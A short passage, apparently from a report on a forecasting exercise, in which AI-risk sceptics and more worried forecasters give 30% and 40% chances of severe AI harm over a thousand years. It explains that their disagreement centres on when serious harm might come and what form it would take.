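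The discussions did clarify where the two groups disagreed. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity over the next thousand years, including extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon serious harm might come and what form it would take. This helps explain why a few years of evidence may not settle the argument, although both sides should find it much easier to agree on and score questions about the speed of AI progress over the next year or two.
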